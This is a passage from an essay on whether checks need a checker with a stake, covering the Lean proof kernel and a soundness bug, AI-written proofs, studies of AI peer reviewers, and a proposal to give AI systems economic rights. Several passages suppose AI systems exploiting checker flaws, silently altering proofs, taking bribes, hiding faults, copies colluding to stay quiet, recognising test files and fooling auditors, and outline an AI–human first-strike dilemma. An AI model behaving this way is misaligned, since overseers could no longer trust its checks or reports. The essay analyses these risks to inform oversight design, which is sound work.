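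The Lean manual distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means. For proofs that might be deceptive, it recommends that someone write the statement in a trusted file. A tool then runs the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. People still have to understand the statement and its definitions, but they can leave a proof of thousands of lines to the kernel.

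Szeider read the Lean statement of OpenAI's result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it correctly states the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the one in the paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its printed one, according to its paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Other copies of the models that wrote the Lean proof also reviewed it. Copies may misread a definition in the same way, whether or not they have anything to lose.

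Even when the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, a checked proof does not guarantee that the written argument is correct, because an AI system translating it may repair a bad step without flagging the change or take another route. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in its paper. Such a mismatch leaves the formal theorem proved, but readers of the paper cannot rely on Lean to verify the written argument.

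The kernel is still a check, just as a smoke alarm is a check on fires even though it misses burglars. But the reply leaves standing a narrower condition, that purpose and stake are necessary when a checker has to use discretion because nobody can write down in advance what counts as an error. This version covers fewer checks but keeps the same meaning of "check".

### The people who maintain the checker

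Another reply is that every device has somebody with a stake behind it. In July 2026, the developers of the proof checker Lean fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even a contradiction, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). The bug was discovered after the kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the report, according to their account, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They had good reason to hurry, since mathematicians would abandon a proof checker that accepted false theorems.

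The developers' stake may explain why Lean is reliable and stays that way. But if they all retired tomorrow, a copy of the kernel on somebody's laptop would still reject the proof that starts with "12 is a multiple of 3", just as a circuit breaker keeps working after its manufacturer goes bankrupt. The reply does give the reliability version some support, because devices eventually need repairs and the people who repair them need a reason to do so. However, a volunteer who cares about mathematics has such a reason without having any stake.

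The reply also makes the stake condition too easy to meet. A benefits officer who approves everything without reading it usually has a director who could lose her job in a scandal. If a distant person's stake is enough for Lean to meet the condition, it should be enough for the officer too, and the condition no longer distinguishes a real check from a rubber stamp.

Having nothing to lose is even an advantage here. Strulovici's monitors needed ever larger rewards to stop them from taking bribes, but a company that wants a false theorem approved cannot bribe or threaten the kernel. The company has to find a bug, and a second program may not have the same one. An independently written checker called nanoda did not have the bug in Lean's kernel. However, it had an unrelated bug, and a single proof could exploit both bugs at once, so the developers advised users to update both programs.

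### Tools and checkers

Someone might instead say that people do the checking and use Lean and the breaker as tools, just as a doctor uses a thermometer to examine a patient.

This fits a mathematician who runs Lean on her own proof and reads the result. It fits a circuit breaker less well, because the breaker can cut the power while everyone is asleep. Programmers can also set up Lean to check each new theorem submitted to a shared library and block the submission if the proof fails. A person had to arrange this, but that doesn't distinguish Lean from the benefits officer, whom a person also had to appoint.

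The defender could insist that only people can be checkers. European law similarly assigns oversight of high-risk AI to natural persons, and there may be good reasons to want a person who can answer questions. But the dispute is about which arrangements stop errors, and limiting checkers to people settles it by definition. Of the three replies, only the one about specification works without redefining "check", and a defender who relies on it gives up the claim that every check needs a purpose and a stake.

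### From correctness to merit

A theorem can be correct without being worth anyone's time. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT is no better than trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem still matters because other results about how hard problems are to solve assumed the hypothesis, but the kernel plays no part in that judgment.

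In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) think mathematicians risk losing sight of this difference. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that a theorem becomes accepted through a social process in which people read it, criticise it, generalise it and absorb it into their own work. They now call OpenAI's 722 papers "industrial pollution", because people don't have enough attention to give them all. This is a good argument that mathematicians need more than Lean to understand and use a result, but a weaker one against relying on Lean for correctness, since tired human readers miss sign errors.

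In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Fortnow expected that AI systems would soon translate well-written proofs into a language such as Lean. Referees could then spend less time checking correctness and more time judging whether a paper deserved publication. That judgement requires discretion, so the narrower stake condition would still apply to referees.

### Why AI might not count as a peer

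Akhil Bhardwaj, who teaches at the University of Bath School of Management, argues that AI should not take over that part. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review*, makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Peer review is a conversation among people who share a field and its disputes, and finding errors is only part of it.
2. AI systems belong to no such community. They have no stake in whether a finding is true and cannot be embarrassed to be wrong.
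3. An author can question and persuade a human reviewer, but it is unclear what it would mean to persuade a bot.
4. If a bot's report decides what happens to a paper, nobody clearly answers for the decision.
5. So only a human peer can judge whether a work belongs in the shared conversation.

Because of the first step, figures on error rates don't count against the argument. An AI reviewer that caught every mistake would still not be a peer, just as a perfectly accurate benefits officer might lack the standing to decide claims. Bhardwaj's case is therefore mostly about legitimacy. He also doubts the quality of AI reviews, which he says imitate the surface of a referee's report without understanding. This is similar to Haugeland's view that computers don't give a damn.

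Human reviewers do not fully meet the standard either. An anonymous referee answers to the editor but not to the authors, and Bhardwaj accepts that ego and personal gain can bias reviewers.

The fourth step is about arrangements that a journal can change. For example, an editor who uses an AI report could sign the decision and answer the author's questions. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, a 2025 paper by Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, recommends a limited role for AI under human supervision. The blog post *Should a language model review your paper?* (2026) explains that, under this proposal, AI would help with narrow tasks such as finding errors, and people would make the judgments. It adds that an overworked reviewer may let the model write the whole report and only skim it. An editor cannot see this, and the reviewer's signature then hides how little the reviewer checked.

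### Rating the reviewers' criticisms

Bhardwaj's doubts about quality are easier to test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared the journals' original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews of the same manuscripts by three AI models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). The models could also read the supplementary files and any computer code.

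The researchers then split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists who knew the relevant fields spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The other two models did about as well as the best-rated human, and all three models did better than the lowest-rated human on each quality. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

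Kim and colleagues may have helped the models by telling them to make at most five criticisms and to support each with quotations. The human reviewers had no such instructions. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and human reviews 8.8. At those lengths, the AI's score of 60.0% means about 2.5 good criticisms per review, and the best-rated humans' 48.2% means about 4.2. Those humans may have written shorter reviews than average, but the AI's higher percentage does not necessarily mean that it found more problems.

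The study still counts against the claim that discretionary review needs a reviewer with something to lose. Judging whether a flaw is significant takes more than a fixed rule, and AI reviewers with nothing at stake often did it well. About a quarter of the problems they raised appeared in no human review, so leaving out the AI reviewers would have lost some useful criticism. But the study did not measure how many serious errors each reviewer missed, or test whether AI reviewers would have done better with something at stake.

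The AI reviewers' weaknesses do not seem to come from a lack of motivation either. Most of their incorrect criticisms came from a poor grasp of a subfield's methods, losing track of long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor faults. Two AI reviewers also made the same point more often than two humans did (21% overlap against 3%). Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement human reviewers, and warn that a panel of AI reviewers would probably offer less variety. A penalty for missed errors would not give a model knowledge it lacks or make three similar models produce more varied criticisms.

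Human verdicts are an unreliable standard for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The reviewers had purposes and reputations, but acceptance still depended heavily on who reviewed the paper.

### A page from 1979

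People who want to keep machines out of such decisions often quote a line from IBM that a computer can never be held accountable, and that therefore "a computer must never make a management decision".

The origin of the line is uncertain. The programmer Simon Willison gathered what people knew about it in a 2025 blog post, *A computer can never be held accountable*. A photograph of the page appeared on Twitter in 2017, and the person who posted it said the page came from a 1979 internal IBM training course. A flood later destroyed the page, and IBM's archivists could not find another copy. The best available evidence is the photograph and that person's word, which is not enough to treat the line as IBM's official policy.

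The IBM line is about who may decide, and it implies less about who may check. If an AI system reads every decision a manager makes and flags the doubtful ones, the manager still decides and can still answer for the result. The benefits agency could have an AI system examine the officer's decisions and send her a list of files to reread. A system that can block a payment by itself is closer to making a decision, so the IBM line gives more reason to worry about it.

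The argument also depends on the unstated premise that only someone who can be held accountable should make management decisions. This is a claim about legitimacy, which could be true even if computers made better decisions than managers. It does not imply that an unaccountable computer will miss errors.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Bhardwaj and the IBM line take it for granted that machines have no stake. It might be possible to give them one.

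Developers train models with rewards and penalties, but this does not by itself create a stake in the sense used here. Training changes how a model behaves later. A finished model that reviews a benefits file may not expect to be better or worse off afterwards. Developers can also withdraw a model that checks badly, much as Taleb and Sandis thought exposure removes bad drivers from the road. That can improve the models in use even if no model minds being withdrawn.

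To have a stake, an AI reviewer would need goals beyond the present file, something to lose that mattered to those goals, and an expectation of losing it by checking badly. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) could supply the second. They imagine future AI systems that can carry out long-term plans and have goals that conflict with human ones. Humans can switch off or change such systems at will, and the systems may be able to do humans great harm, so each side has a reason to strike first.

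Salib and Goldstein treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Suppose mutual peace is worth 3 to each side. If one side attacks and the other stays peaceful, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is therefore better both against a peaceful opponent (4 instead of 3) and against an attacker (1 instead of 0).

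They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They argue that a right not to be needlessly harmed would do little because it would not create continuing gains from cooperation. Economic rights would let humans and AI systems trade. If trade added 2 a year for ten years, peace would be worth 23, and attacking a peaceful opponent would no longer be the better choice. Each side would still need to expect peace from the other, since attacking would remain better than staying peaceful and being attacked.

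The proposed rights are meant to prevent conflict, and they would give an AI system a stake in good relations with humans rather than in the accuracy of a particular check. But an AI that owned money could also risk some of it on its accuracy. The benefits agency might take a deposit from an AI reviewer and deduct £250 whenever it missed a planted error. This would work only if the AI wanted the money for something and believed that the agency would take it.

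A reviewer with property could also take bribes, unlike the Lean kernel. It would have a reason to hide its faults if it expected to lose its rights when humans found them. If copies of the reviewer shared the same goals, a copy paid to expose another's errors might gain more by staying quiet. An agency that gave its AI reviewer a stake would take on many of the problems it already has with human monitors.

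### Training a careful checker

It may be simpler to train an AI to check carefully. The incentive argument depends on a reviewer who dislikes effort and would rather go home. A model does not get bored on its 180th file, and if training has made it examine every file properly, it needs no penalty to keep doing so. The reliability version of the condition is largely a claim about how people behave when they have nothing to lose, and it is not obvious why it should apply to a model that stays the same from day to day.

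The agency would still have to check whether the training had worked. A model can learn to produce reports that look careful if its trainers reward that. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as proofs designed to deceive, because an AI may exploit a flaw in the checker instead of proving the theorem. An AI that reviews benefit files could similarly learn which errors its trainers usually look for and neglect the rest.

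Giving an overseer something to lose does not avoid this difficulty, because training and penalties both depend on somebody being able to recognise a missed error. An auditor who cannot tell a careful report from a careless one will reward the wrong reports in training and impose the wrong penalties afterwards.

An AI reviewer is at least easier to test than a person. The agency can have the same model review 10,000 files with planted errors overnight, which an officer could not do. But the results will be misleading if the model can recognise the test files, and the agency has to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

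A stake might still be useful as a backup. If training has left a model with the wrong goals and nobody has noticed, a penalty could make it check well anyway, much as an indifferent officer works harder when she expects an audit. But this helps only if the model cares about the penalty and cannot fool the auditor. If it can fool the auditor, giving it money and legal rights to lose might make it more dangerous.
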